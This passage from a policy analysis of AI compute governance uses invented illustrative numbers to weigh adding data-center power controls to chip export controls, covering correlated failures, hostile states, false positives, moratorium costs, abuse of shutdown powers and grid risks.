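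It would be simpler to write the limit in terms of chip performance, as the US export rules do, and use megawatts only to decide which sites must report. The Sanders bill avoids some of the problem by banning upgrades, so the owner of an existing data center couldn't replace its chips with faster ones. But the bill doesn't define "upgrade", so it's unclear whether swapping a broken chip for a newer model would count.

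### How much a second control adds

The case for layering rests on the idea that different controls fail at different times. A simple illustration shows how much this matters. The numbers are invented, because nobody has measured how often either kind of control works. Suppose chip controls catch 70 percent of violations and power controls catch 40 percent. Chip controls alone would miss 30 percent. If the two fail independently, the share that escapes both is

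0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18, or 18 percent

The power controls catch fewer than half of the violations, but adding them still reduces the number that escape by two-fifths. The result changes if violations that escape one control also tend to escape the other. Statisticians measure this tendency with a correlation, written ρ, which is zero when the failures are unrelated. The share that escapes both becomes

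0.18 + ρ × √(0.30 × 0.70 × 0.60 × 0.40) = 0.18 + 0.224ρ

| Correlation between failures | Violations that escape both | Share of chip-control failures that power controls catch |
|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 12% | 59% |
| 0 | 18% | 40% |
| 0.25 | 24% | 21% |
| 0.53 | 30% | None |

If the correlation between chip-control failures and power-control failures is 0.25, power controls provide only about half the benefit they would if the failures were independent. At 0.53, they provide none, because everything that gets past the chip controls also gets past the power controls. The correlation can also be negative. For example, if smuggled chips tended to end up in large data centers in countries with strict permits, power controls would be strongest where chip controls had failed.

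A hostile government is probably the most important reason the two controls would fail together, because it can shelter smugglers and also runs its own grid. Suppose half of all violations happen in cooperative countries, where chip controls catch 90 percent and power controls catch 80 percent. The other half happen in a hostile state, where chip controls catch 50 percent and power controls catch none. The averages are still 70 and 40 percent. Even if the two controls fail independently within each country, 26 percent of violations escape both, nearly all of them in the hostile state. Using both controls would catch 98 percent of violations in the cooperative countries, which were already the easiest to control, but adding power controls would catch nothing more in the hostile state.

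Both controls can also fail together within a single country. One administration can relax both, as the Trump administration did when it allowed H200 sales to China and made permits easier to get at home. Both controls may also depend on one agency, or on the same false declaration from a shell company. The Sanders bill has this weakness because it puts both controls in one law, which Congress could repeal with one vote. County boards and state air agencies are more independent of Washington, but they have no authority over AI.

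The calculation also ignores violators' ability to adapt. Someone who has smuggled 10,000 chips will look for a place where nobody asks about electricity, so the correlation would probably rise as people learned how the controls worked. The UAE has the opposite incentive, because breaking its security terms with the United States would put future chip licenses at risk.

### The costs of adding power controls

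A second control also flags operators who have done nothing wrong. Suppose 10 of 1,000 data centers are breaking the rules, and power controls flag 40 percent of the violators and 5 percent of the others. Officials would investigate 4 violators and about 50 innocent operators. That may be acceptable if an investigation means answering a few questions, but much less so if it delays construction by a year.

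The moratorium would delay harmless users much more than the other designs would. Purser estimates that AI made up about a quarter of data center work in 2025, and the bill's equipment test would also cover large cloud sites that serve banks and online shops. Unlike New York's order, the bill has no exemptions for research or medical care. An industry group, the Data Center Coalition, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that a moratorium "risks rationing access to digital services". The industry has an interest in saying so, but demand for ordinary computing was growing before the AI boom, and a freeze with no end date would eventually make that computing more expensive.

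A government could abuse the power to shut down data centers by cutting off a newspaper's servers or a political opponent's cloud provider and calling it an AI emergency. Customer records that help a regulator find a dangerous training run could also help it find dissidents. Sensible protections would include requiring one agency to request a cutoff and another to approve it, having each order expire after a few days, and giving the operator a quick court hearing. These protections would slow the response, which is a drawback in a fast-moving emergency.

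The switch could also damage the grid. In July 2024, a fault on a power line in Northern Virginia made about 60 data centers change to backup power at once. Demand fell by 1,500 megawatts within moments, and operators had to act to keep the voltage from rising too far. An order to disconnect several large campuses could have a similar effect unless the utility disconnected them in stages. Anyone who hacked the disconnection equipment could cause the same problem on purpose.

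Power controls can make chip controls less effective by moving chips to places where they are harder to track. In the invented example, suppose strict permits at home push so much construction abroad that chip controls catch only 50 percent of violations instead of 70. Half would then get past the chip controls, and power controls would miss 60 percent of those. The share that escaped both would be 30 percent, the same as with the original chip controls alone, so the country would have taken on the burden of restricting electricity without any gain in security.
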